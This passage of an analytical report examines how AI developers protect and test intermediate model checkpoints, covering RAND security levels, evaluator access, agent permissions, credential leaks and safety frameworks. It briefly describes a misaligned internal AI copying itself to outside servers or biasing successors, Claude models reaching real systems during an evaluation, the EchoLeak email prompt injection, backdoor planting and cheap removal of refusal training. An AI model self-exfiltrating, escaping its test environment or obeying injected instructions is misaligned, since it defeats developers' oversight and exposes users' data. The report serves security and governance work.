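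The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about capping output. Some thought it would be extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and very harmful to that work. The example above supports part of the objection, since the activations from a single document would use up more than a month's quota. But researchers can often analyse the activations on the server and take out only a graph or a table of results. RAND expects developers to need new tools for this, partly so that people don't use up their quota by accident.

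Caps also depend on the weights being large, and RAND concedes that the approach might stop working if much smaller models became dangerous. Caps don't protect know-how either, because a new training method can be described in a few kilobytes. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up from RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that weights can be kept on a few secured servers, whereas methods also exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. They add that access to the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A researcher with capped access to K88-W could not take the model to a competitor, but could take what they had learned by studying it.

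### How many people, and who approves a copy

Fewer people with access means fewer accounts to steal and fewer employees to bribe or blackmail. If every authorised person has the same independent chance $p$ of being compromised in a given year, the chance that it happens to at least one of $n$ people is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With an invented but not absurd $p$ of 1%, this gives 18% for 20 people, 39% for 50, 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500. RAND's ceilings follow the same logic and are lowest for the most damaging action.

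The ceilings were among the most disputed points in RAND's interviews. Some experts strongly insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts the number of authorised people aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that better interfaces ease the conflict, since a researcher who can do the job through a reviewed function doesn't have to count towards the ceiling of 20, 50 or 100 people. However, RAND's numbers don't fit together well. Its example gives a quota to 50 accounts, but its ceiling for capped access is 100 people, and 100 full quotas would let out 1.2 terabytes a year. The ceilings are therefore best read as orders of magnitude.

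Several people have to approve each full copy, so an attacker cannot make one with a single stolen account. RAND wants the approvers to include a key executive, such as the chief information security officer. The rule fits deliberate copying, such as equipping a new data centre, but no executive could individually approve the 2,160 hourly saves in the earlier 90-day example. A workable reading is that the executive approves the run's saving schedule and storage locations once, and any copy going elsewhere needs its own approval, as the transfer of K88-W to the research cluster would.

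At RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), permissions must be renewed periodically so that people don't keep access they no longer need. At least two people must approve any change to the code that guards the weights, and security staff review sensitive actions in advance, which RAND admits may cause significant delays. Released models require fewer of these approvals because their weights rarely change and the staff who run them seldom need to inspect the weights.

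### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators often use intermediate checkpoints too. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that pre-release tests typically use development checkpoints. Their report, published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, one of the companies that grant such access, helped fund the project.

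Hurel and colleagues distinguish three access levels. At AL1, the evaluator sends prompts and sees the answers, with only basic documentation. AL2 adds partial access to the model's internals, such as next-token probabilities, and may allow fine-tuning. At AL3, the evaluator can see everything, including weights, activations and training data. Their report then rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of harm. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access.

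| Type of access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safety controls | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | medium | n/a | high | medium | medium |
| Reading the internals | high | n/a | medium | medium | n/a |
| Changing the internals | medium | high | high | medium | high |
| Servers and other infrastructure | medium | medium | low | high | high |

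Changing a model's internals is rated the riskiest type of access overall. Someone with that access can plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, and every later user of the checkpoint gets the altered version. Sending prompts and reading answers is rated among the least risky, but it still gets a medium rating for theft, because an evaluator could train another model on the answers. The ratings are expert judgments, and Hurel and colleagues stress that they are only indicative.

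The table does not show which checkpoint the evaluator receives, though this can matter as much as the type of access. A helpful-only model can answer prompts that a released model would refuse, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to provide versions without mitigations where appropriate.

Restricting evaluators' access also has drawbacks. Hurel and colleagues cite research arguing that tests limited to prompts and answers can lead evaluators to misidentify the cause of a model's behaviour. They also cite a British government paper that describes evaluators struggling to get the information they need. According to other work they cite, some developers give outsiders almost no access to non-public models.

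RAND's SL3 rules bar third-party services from accessing the weights, but they are still compatible with AL3 if evaluators work on the developer's own servers, in an environment that lets them study the weights but not export them. Hurel and colleagues recommend this among their controls against theft. Sending files out is much riskier, and it led to the LLaMA leak mentioned earlier, after Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. In the earlier example, the tester's copy of K88-A would break the SL3 rule because it is held on the tester's own servers.

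Hurel and colleagues recommend passwords and keys that expire automatically, contracts with an end date, and a checklist for when an evaluator finishes, so that access doesn't outlast its purpose. They make the developer responsible for the automatic expiry, and the developer and the evaluator jointly responsible for most of the other measures.

An evaluator's test environment also determines what the model can reach. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were deliberately running without their cyber safeguards for an evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that an outside partner's test environment was misconfigured and the models got onto the internet. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company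 later searched about 481 million transcripts and found four evaluations in which this had happened, all built by the same partner. Before giving an evaluator a version with fewer restrictions, a developer therefore has to check the network around the test as carefully as it checks the evaluator's staff.

### AI agents with staff permissions

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps by running programs itself. A researcher can ask one to fine-tune a checkpoint in ten different ways overnight and report which worked best. Delaney and Acharya (2025) write in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that AI systems used inside companies increasingly have access to code and training infrastructure. Developers do not appear to publish exactly which permissions these agents hold, so the following analysis assumes the simplest arrangement, in which the agent works under the account of the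 researcher who started it.

RAND's access ceilings then become much less useful, because they count only people. If a hundred authorised researchers each run twenty agents, two thousand agents are allowed to run arbitrary code next to the weights. The logs show only the researcher's name, so an investigator cannot easily tell which actions were an agent's.

Output caps have a similar problem. At 100 bits a second, a person who reads for eight hours takes in about 360 kilobytes. An agent can use the full 9.6 megabytes that the 400-kilobyte server emits every day. RAND's SL3 also includes automatic alerts for unusually long connections and sharp rises in traffic. Agents cause both in their ordinary work, so the alerts would either go off constantly or need much looser settings.

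Outsiders may also be able to steer an agent without stealing a password. Hurel and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant send private data to an outside server. A research agent that reads web pages or downloads code while it has access to a checkpoint is open to the same kind of attack. The agent could also misbehave on its own. Delaney and Acharya warn that a compromised or misaligned system inside a company could copy itself to outside servers or plant subtle biases in its successors, though they cite no case of this. Hurel and colleagues' risk ratings don't cover this risk, because their report considers only harm that people cause or enable.

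A few rules would close the obvious gaps, though they are inferences from RAND's measures for people:

- Each agent gets its own identity, linked to a responsible person, with access only to the checkpoints its task requires. The access ends with the task.
- Whatever the agent takes out counts towards that person's quota and the overall cap.
- An agent cannot be one of the people who approve a copy or a change to the code guarding the weights.
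- An agent that can read weights has no open connection to the internet.

The last rule reduces an agent's usefulness the most, since much of that usefulness comes from looking things up. A developer can limit the loss by giving one agent access to the internet and another access to the weights, and passing only short, checked messages between them. An agent may do such work only if the company has separately approved the model for internal use.

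### Two cases of access without theft

Two incidents since 2025 show how outsiders can end up using models that a company meant to restrict. No one reported a theft of weights in either incident.

On July 13, 2025, Marko Elez, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, published a script on GitHub that contained a private API key for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The key gave access to at least 52 models, the newest created four days earlier, according to a security consultant quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2025). The script disappeared from GitHub soon after the consultant alerted Elez, but the key still worked when the article came out. Delaney and Acharya call the 52 models internal, but KrebsOnSecurity writes only that xAI used them, so it is unclear how many were unreleased. In May 2025, KrebsOnSecurity had already reported on another leaked key, which was on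 GitHub for two months and gave access to models made for internal data from SpaceX and Tesla.

The other incident concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected companies because of its ability to find security flaws. On the day of its announcement in April 2026, a few members of a private online forum began using it without permission. Bloomberg's account relies on an unnamed source, but screenshots and a live demonstration supported it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic. They guessed the model's online location from how Anthropic had named earlier models, which they knew from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training company (Tom's Hardware, *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*).

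The group kept using the model and reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks, requesting simple websites and the like so that Anthropic would not notice. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign of a breach beyond the contractor's environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Tom's Hardware writes that the breach may also have exposed other unreleased Anthropic models, but this is unconfirmed.

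*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how members of a forum used a contractor's login to reach the model. The headline calls this a leak, but the users only sent prompts and got answers. They couldn't remove the model's safety training or run it on their own machines, and Anthropic could end their access, which no developer can do once somebody has the weights. David Lindner, a security executive interviewed in the article, concludes that China must already have breached the model, but that doesn't follow from this incident. He is more convincing about the number of people with access. Anthropic had chosen only about 40 companies, but thousands of their employees probably had access, and he thought that made unauthorised use nearly inevitable.

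Ordinary controls would have reduced the damage in both incidents. If xAI had issued a separate key for each model, the leaked key would have opened one model instead of 52, and automatic expiry would have limited how long the key worked. In the Mythos case, knowing a model's address should not have been enough to use it. The system probably checked that the contractor had a valid account but not whether that account was allowed to use this model. A company with dozens of unreleased checkpoints on its servers has to check permission for each one, and it can't assume that nobody will guess their names.

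## Choosing how strongly to protect a checkpoint against theft

Strict access rules slow research, and a large training run can produce hundreds of checkpoints. Developers therefore have to decide how strongly to protect each one, based on which attackers they want to stop and what a thief would gain.

### The attackers behind RAND's five levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation. Each security level should stop most attacks by one class and by all weaker classes, and includes every measure from the levels below.

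| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access control, ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or look for easy targets | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a dedicated system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two independent layers of security |
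| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, output limits enforced by hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Measures that Delaney and Acharya compare to the protection of nuclear weapons |

To decide which measures belong at each security level (SL), RAND asked its experts to score how feasible each of 38 ways of stealing weights is for each class of attacker, from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5. A measure first appears at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks. Eight methods scored 1 for every class up to criminal syndicates but higher for states, so a company moving from SL3 to SL4 has to defend against attacks it could previously ignore. The experts agreed less about what states can do than about what amateurs and criminals can do, so the upper levels are less certain.

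A security level describes a system, and the same weights can be in several systems at once. RAND considered five environments: training, research on large trained models, internal deployment, public services, and copies that another organisation runs. Intermediate checkpoints are mostly in the training and research environments. If the servers that answer customers have SL4 protection, but K88-W from the earlier example is on a research cluster at SL2, a thief only has to get past the SL2 protection.

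### What triggers stronger protection

Most leading developers have published a safety framework, a policy that ties protective measures to a model's dangerous abilities. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which stronger measures apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025. All except the one from the Korean company Naver cover the security of weights. The table shows the five best-known developers.

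| Framework | What triggers stronger protection | Conditions for halting development | Timetable for tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (since replaced) | The model reaches a capability threshold | yes | yes |
| OpenAI, version 2 | The model reaches a threshold or, for the most dangerous abilities, OpenAI forecasts that it will | yes | yes |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | The model reaches a "Critical Capability Level" | yes | yes |
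| Meta | An assessment puts the model at a risk threshold | yes | yes |
| xAI | Numerical thresholds that xAI "may utilize" | no | no |

In all five, the level of protection depends more on a model's abilities than on its release date. But without a timetable for tests, a developer might not notice that a model in training has crossed a threshold. The wording "may utilize" also leaves xAI free not to act on its own numbers.

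OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model makes existing dangers significantly worse, while a Critical one creates a new kind of threat without precedent. Four different events can require action:

| Event | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| A forecast | Work on safeguards starts when a model seems likely to cross a threshold. For Critical, extra safeguards apply already |
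| A test result during development | Stronger security at High. At Critical, development stops until OpenAI has defined a sufficient standard |
| Large-scale internal use | Safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, if it is High in cybersecurity |
| Outside release | Safeguards against misuse, if it is High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity |

The measures for internal use and release do little against theft. OpenAI decides how to protect the weights based on forecasts and test results, so a checkpoint can need protection even if OpenAI never plans to use or release it. Its rule for the most dangerous models requires "additional safeguards (safety and security controls) during development" for those that "have reached or are forecasted to reach Critical capability in a Tracked Category".

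That text dates from April 15, 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it would revise the framework. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, still linked to the April 2025 update when it named Astra as the first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. On November 5, OpenAI gave the same rating to a model built to find and exploit security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

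In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. Judging by the link, it did not. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether the company followed its rule on stopping development. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run, but it allowed Astra training and tests that met its new security requirements. OpenAI itself judges whether those requirements meet the Critical standard.

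OpenAI's security measures for High models include encryption, strict limits on access, outside audits and round-the-clock on-call staff. OpenAI does not specify which class of attacker these measures should stop, so nobody can match them to a RAND security level. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about the safeguards in the 2025 revision, arguing that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

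The framework also lets OpenAI judge which checkpoint to assess. If forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, OpenAI selects "an appropriate checkpoint during development" to represent the run. Fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model below High ordinarily need no further measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. This avoids much testing, but how well OpenAI protects related checkpoints then depends on its assessment of a single checkpoint.

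### What a thief gains

Someone who has stolen a model's weights needs little else to use them. RAND names two other requirements, computing power and the model's architecture. In 2024 it estimated that the computing power for a GPT-4-class model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, which at that price would be enough to generate more than 15 trillion tokens.

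Stealing a checkpoint without refusal training, rather than one with it, saves a thief very little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites several experiments on removing safety training. One team removed it from Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 of computing, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional numbers without changing the original weights. Another team needed only about a hundred training examples to remove it. These models were older and much smaller than today's, and newer safety training may be harder to remove. Even so, if the cost grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the same job on a model the size of Mistral Large 4 would cost about $3,000.

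Stolen weights come without the filters and monitoring that surround a released model, because those run on the developer's servers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates the released GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. Someone who stole its weights could remove its refusals and would then have much the same tool as someone who stole a late checkpoint.

OpenAI's list of possible safeguards includes "unlearning", which is further training that erases specific dangerous knowledge rather than teaching the model to refuse. Checkpoints saved before unlearning still contain that knowledge, while a thief with the released version would have to restore it. So if a developer relies on unlearning, those earlier checkpoints are more valuable to a thief than the released weights.

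The training stage matters as well. A thief who takes a base model such as K88 has to post-train it. A rival developer can do that and might even prefer to start from a base model, while a criminal group may lack the skill.

Otherwise, the gain depends on how capable the checkpoint is and what outsiders can get without stealing anything.

| Stolen weights | What outsiders can already get | What the thief gains |
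|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from the first days of a run | Stronger models, free to download | Almost no new ability, perhaps clues about training |
| Late checkpoint of a model due for open release in a month | Weaker models | About a month's lead |
| K88-W, while the finished model is on sale as a service | The finished model, behind filters | Nearly the same abilities, without filters or a developer who can cut off access |
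| Released weights of that service | The same | The same, with post-training already done |
| Unreleased model, stronger than any on the market | Weaker models | Abilities that nobody else has |

An unreleased model is the most valuable to steal. Delaney and Acharya argue that a state trying to lead in AI rather than follow has to steal models before their release. The advantage of stealing a model shrinks as other developers catch up, and it disappears once an equally capable model is free to download.

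OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. How the rival offers its model matters a lot for theft. Stolen weights still have value if the rival's equally capable model is available only through an interface, because the rival can refuse requests and close accounts.

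### The same protection for every checkpoint, or more for some

The main argument for giving every checkpoint of a capable model the same protection as the final weights is that a thief will go for the least protected copy that is good enough. Uniform protection also spares the developer from classifying hundreds of checkpoints correctly. RAND makes a similar suggestion, that strong measures might apply by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet.

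This approach costs money and slows research because researchers work on checkpoints all day. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its tighter controls in 2026, and it estimated that monitoring increased the computing power needed for the monitored work by about 20%. Those controls aimed mainly to stop models from breaking out of their test environments, but stricter protection against theft would interfere with the same work. According to Delaney and Acharya, SL5 would be prohibitively expensive for any single company, and its isolated networks could drive away staff.

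Supporters of equal protection can reply that restricted interfaces, like those RAND proposes for SL3, allow much of this research to continue. But these interfaces help less with debugging than with routine work. A rule of equal protection may also lead a company to keep everything at SL3 if it can afford SL4 for three models but not for three hundred checkpoints.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes differential security, under which a developer gives its strongest protection to its riskier internal models. Internally used models that pose more risk than the developer's leading public model, such as helpful-only versions and models with extra cyber training, would by default get protection roughly equivalent to SL4 or higher. The developer would start with a limited number of systems and learn from them before extending the measures to the rest. An automated process would triage every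 internal model based on its abilities, its access to company systems, and the harm that could follow if somebody stole or tampered with it.

The essay describes OpenAI's rule for Critical models as a rare acceptance of this principle, but says it is too vague about what the additional security is and when it starts. The essay also identifies two gaps. OpenAI may never test some internal models, and others may be riskier than the High threshold implies without clearly reaching Critical. OpenAI has since narrowed the second gap by applying its strictest requirements to Astra in August 2026, when it could say only that the model might be Critical. The essay predicts that the security will also burden staff, and recommends surveying them about working conditions and offering counselling and flexible hours. It calls for technical and financial help from the US government.

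The proposal's weak point on theft is its emphasis on models without safeguards. Removing refusals takes so little effort that a helpful-only copy of a released closed model is hardly more valuable to a thief than the original. Extra ability is a better reason for stronger protection. In the essay's examples, OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Cyber for additional cyber skills but made GPT-5.5 Cyber mainly more permissive. Missing refusals matter much more when an intruder can only send prompts, as in the Mythos case, because the intruder can't retrain the model. Differential security also covers models in use, so it could leave out a stored checkpoint that no one runs, even though K88 would be just as useful to a thief after sitting unused in the second building.

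Protecting early checkpoints less strictly would save money and effort where the danger is lowest. In a 90-day run, the first 30 daily checkpoints are a third of the daily copies, and freely available models may well outperform them. RAND's recommendations exclude models whose weights are not critical to secure.

Even an early checkpoint contains computing that a competitor would otherwise have to pay for. Delaney and Acharya wrote in 2025 that frontier training runs were approaching $1 billion. If that amount is spent evenly over 90 days, a resumable checkpoint from day 10 represents about $110 million of the spending. A thief would still need the other $890 million, the data and a cluster to finish the run, so this risk comes more from rival developers and states than from criminals. Moving checkpoints to stricter storage later can also leave stray copies behind. Lighter protection makes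 sense only while a downloadable model is clearly stronger than the checkpoint and the run is still far from any threshold. Even then, SL2 would be a sensible minimum, since it mostly consists of good ordinary practice.

### How 35 checkpoints slip through

The distance to a threshold is only known afterwards. In this illustrative example, with invented numbers, a run saves one checkpoint a day. On day 40 the model crosses a capability threshold. Tests show this on day 60, and the company needs 15 days to put stronger controls in place, so they start on day 75. The checkpoints from day 40 to day 74 have been stored under the weaker controls, which makes

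$$75 - 40 = 35$$

Of the 35 resumable checkpoints, 20 were saved before anybody knew and 15 in the time it took to act. With a second copy of each, there are 70 files to steal. For a model the size of Mistral Large 4, the 35 checkpoints take up 441 terabytes, but a thief needs the weights of only one, about half a terabyte after compression.

Testing more often shortens the gap but can't remove it. If a test on day 45 had caught the change, the controls would have started on day 60 and 20 checkpoints would still have been exposed. A forecast lets the company begin before the crossing. Let $f$ be the forecast day, $m$ a margin for error and $b$ the time needed to build the controls. Work then has to start on day

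$$s = f - m - b$$

Suppose researchers expect the crossing on day 45, based on earlier models and the run's progress so far, and allow a ten-day margin. The controls take 15 days to set up, so work starts on day 20 (45 − 10 − 15). The controls are ready on day 35, five days before the real crossing on day 40.

| What the company does | Controls start | Exposed checkpoints | Days of strict controls before the crossing |
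|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the test of day 60 | day 75 | 35 | 0 |
| Acts on a test on day 45 | day 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Acts on a forecast of day 45 | day 35 | 0 | 5 |
| Acts on a forecast of day 60 | day 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Applies strict controls throughout | day 1 | 0 | 39 |

A forecast that is 20 days late still cuts the number of exposed checkpoints from 35 to 10. One that is too early slows research for some days, which is less harmful than a theft. The margin also covers checkpoints saved just before the model crosses the threshold. Day 39's model is nearly as capable as day 40's, and a little more training may take it over the threshold. OpenAI likewise treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because better techniques may reveal greater abilities.

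If the company has acted too late, it can pause the run on day 60 until the controls are ready on day 75. This limits the exposure to the 20 checkpoints it already has, but delays the run by 15 days. On day 75 it also has to move those checkpoints into the stricter system and search the access logs back to day 40, because better storage can't undo an earlier theft.

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it had set out additional security controls, among other steps, in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology. It also started early with Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that stricter measures, including better protection and encryption of the weights, began during the model's development. On August 7 the company concluded that Astra might be Critical. Eleven days later, according to OpenAI, a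 significant number of workloads were still on hold until they could move to environments that met the new requirements. The formal designation came only on September 1, so a rule that waited for it would have taken effect 25 days later than one triggered by the August 7 conclusion.

### How well developers protect their weights today

No known public audit rates a leading developer's protection of its weights on RAND's scale, so the evidence consists of company statements and outsiders' estimates.

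*Closing the AI Security Gap* judges, without offering measurements, that frontier companies are at roughly SL3, which is enough to protect against criminals and insiders but not states. It also cites a string of security failures at Anthropic in 2026, including the Mythos access and the accidental publication of source code for the company's programming tool, as signs of a low baseline. Those failures show that basic mistakes happen, though none of them exposed weights.

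Google has claimed less protection. Delaney and Acharya report that its model card for Gemini 2.5 describes the model as "aligned with RAND SL2". They add that outsiders cannot say exactly what security level each company has reached. That statement is from 2025 and may be out of date.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes some measures that belong to SL4, as the essay points out. One is binary allowlisting, which lets a machine run only approved programs. Anthropic also limits how much data can leave its network, but it enforces the limit in the network, while SL4 would require enforcing it in hardware. RAND's levels require all of their measures together, so having a few SL4 measures doesn't put a company at SL4.

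OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is unusually specific about protecting unreleased weights. It lists encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by several people. OpenAI also limits how fast a model's parameters can be accessed through an interface, which resembles RAND's output caps, but it gives no figures. The framework's risk assessments mainly cover externally deployed models, and some internal ones, so it is unclear whether every stored checkpoint gets all of these protections.

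In November 2026 OpenAI said that it now trains frontier models with no live internet access and cuts the whole training cluster off from the internet. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI relies most on isolation during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, and requires a safety review before a model moves on to internal or external use. The isolation is meant to contain the model, but it also makes it harder for a remote thief to get checkpoints out. Insiders with physical access and copies on research clusters with looser rules would need to be dealt with separately.

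## Testing a model that is still changing

How strongly a developer protects a checkpoint depends on test results, but each test measures only one set of weights, and training usually continues during testing. A run can produce hundreds of checkpoints, far more than anyone can examine closely, so the developer has to choose which ones to test for dangerous abilities, when to test them, and how thoroughly. Choosing which weights to test is easier before a release, because testers can concentrate on the version about to go out.

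Testing a model thoroughly takes a lot of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, covers automated questions and tasks in biology, cybersecurity and AI research. It also covers sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help out of the models, and a trial of how much the models help people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Automated questions can run overnight on any checkpoint, but trials with human participants take much longer, and the model may have had weeks of further training by the time they finish. Most developers therefore plan light tests for many versions and full assessments for a few.

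### When developers promise to test

METR quotes most developers' testing schedules in its December 2025 comparison of safety frameworks. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, so its row comes from version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Developer | During development | At release and afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Light tests during pretraining and after it, deeper ones if the model shows frontier abilities | Light tests before deployment, then at least every six months |
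| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Automated benchmarks, for example when a pretraining or post-training run ends | Risk assessment at the first outside release, and for later versions with meaningful new abilities |
| Meta | Tests on "a first checkpoint", further ones if it performs well enough | Tests fitted to the planned form of release |
| Amazon | Ongoing tests, including during training | Tests before deployment and before major updates |
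| OpenAI, version 2 | One chosen checkpoint, if forecasts point to a severe risk | Every frontier model due for outside release, and updates with unexpectedly large gains |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold | The same rule |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No fixed interval | A risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model |

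Microsoft names the stages of a run most clearly. None of these rules sets the number of checkpoints to test, and Meta's "first checkpoint" could come at almost any point in training. OpenAI's rule on updates has a different problem, because the company can't tell whether an update's gains are unexpected until someone measures them. OpenAI addresses this with automated tests that it can repeat often. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more frequently, "sometimes without major new training runs".

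Two of the rows may soon be out of date. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on April 17, 2026, and the blog post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that it restructures the risk management section. OpenAI is rewriting its framework and, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), is also introducing alignment and security safeguards earlier in development, and stronger ones when it scales up post-training.

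The EU's code of practice also separates light tests from full ones. Under a measure that METR quotes, signatories run the light tests at trigger points based on, for example, time, training compute or stage of development, and must run the full assessment at least before the model goes on the market. Signatories choose their own trigger points, so two of them could test at very different moments in otherwise similar training runs.

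### Rules based on training compute

Some earlier schedules were based on computation instead of stages. The usual unit was effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. In an example from Anthropic, tripling both increases effective compute ninefold.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in October 2024 required a full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed in full, or after six months of post-training improvements. The first version, from September 2023, set the interval at three months and also asked for tests that would give warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up away from a dangerous threshold.

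The buffer was important because a fourfold interval is long. In a 90-day run that uses the same chips and methods throughout, effective compute grows in proportion to the days. After a test on day 22.5, the next is due on

$$22.5 \times 4 = 90$$

which is the last day of the run. If the model crosses a threshold on day 40, as in the earlier example, nobody finds out for 50 days. But if the test on day 22.5 shows that the threshold is at least a sixfold increase away, the model cannot reach it before day 135. A fourfold interval is safe with a sixfold buffer and can fail badly without one.

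Anthropic could not establish the buffer with confidence. In a review of its first year under the policy, posted on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) reported that the tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to show a sixfold buffer, so it relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. Its latest tests had also finished three days after the three-month deadline, and some lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic considered the risk minimal in each case. It dropped the exact buffer from the October 2024 policy, saying the science of evaluations was not mature enough for such predictions. It lengthened the interval because three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones.

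The complete rewrite of February 2026 replaced the old schedule with the current one, which sets deadlines for publishing analyses but none for testing a model in training. The risk reports cover all models that Anthropic has released. They cover an internal model only if staff already use it and it poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, so they need not cover a checkpoint that nobody uses, however capable it is. Once Anthropic decides that an internal model qualifies, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

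Anthropic's reason for dropping fixed rules is sound, since a compute count can miss what post-training adds. A month of reinforcement learning may change a model's abilities far more than its share of the computation suggests. But a compute rule let the developer see when a test was due without first judging whether the model had become more dangerous.

### Whether the final test covers earlier checkpoints

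Testing mainly at release would be enough if a model's abilities only ever rose during training. The final version would then be the most capable, and a reassuring result for it would hold for every checkpoint before it. Let $s_d(t)$ be the model's skill in a dangerous field $d$ at time $t$, and $T$ the end of training. The argument needs

$$s_d(t) \le s_d(T) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ and every } d$$

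It is not enough for average ability to rise, because a single field in which an earlier checkpoint did better would break the rule.

During much of pretraining, later checkpoints are plausibly at least as capable as earlier ones. The model trains on the same broad kinds of data throughout, and its general skills grow as its prediction error falls. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. A developer that tests the finished base model, and makes sure that refusals or poor prompting do not hide its skills, can reasonably treat the result as an upper limit on the capabilities of checkpoints from the preceding weeks.

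If the finished base model has crossed a threshold, testers can use the same assumption to find out when. Suppose the run saved one checkpoint a day for 90 days. Testers start with the checkpoint from day 45. If it is already over the threshold, they next test one from the first half of the run, and otherwise one from the second half. Each test halves the number of possible days, so seven tests are enough ($2^7 = 128$). The developer then knows which stored copies need stronger protection. The test must use few resources. It must also have little random error, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half.

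During post-training, one checkpoint can be stronger than another in some areas and weaker in others. Anthropic tested several snapshots (its word for checkpoints) of Opus 4 and found that some did better on weapons-related tests and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work. It had seen the same with Claude Sonnet 3.7. The company therefore included the scores of all the snapshots, not just the final model's, in the report on which it based its decision.

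Taking the highest score from any snapshot is cautious, partly because chance tends to push that score above the true success rate. If ten snapshots all have a true success rate of 50% and each answers 20 questions, the best of them will score about 67% on average, which can cause false alarms. This method also does not account for untested snapshots, and there may be hundreds of them.

Refusal training is the most common reason the final model can look less capable than its predecessors, so both Anthropic and OpenAI committed in their frameworks to testing versions that rarely refuse. Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots of Opus 4, but even these occasionally held back. On a test about making influenza virus, the helpful-only model planned to give less detail, for reasons of harmlessness, in about 2% of the transcripts with extended reasoning. If unlearning removes a skill from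 the final model, only tests of earlier checkpoints can reveal it.

The argument also doesn't cover helpful-only versions and other branches. If a team takes a checkpoint from day 88 and gives it a month of reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, the result is a separate model rather than an earlier stage of the released one, so testing the released model doesn't establish an upper limit on what the branch can do.

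The argument also covers only abilities, but testers care about behaviour too. A tendency to deceive, or to obey harmful instructions, need not rise steadily during training. Developers look for such flaws and fix them, so a clean result for the final model may mean only that they fixed a flaw that earlier checkpoints still have.

### The Claude Opus 4 snapshot

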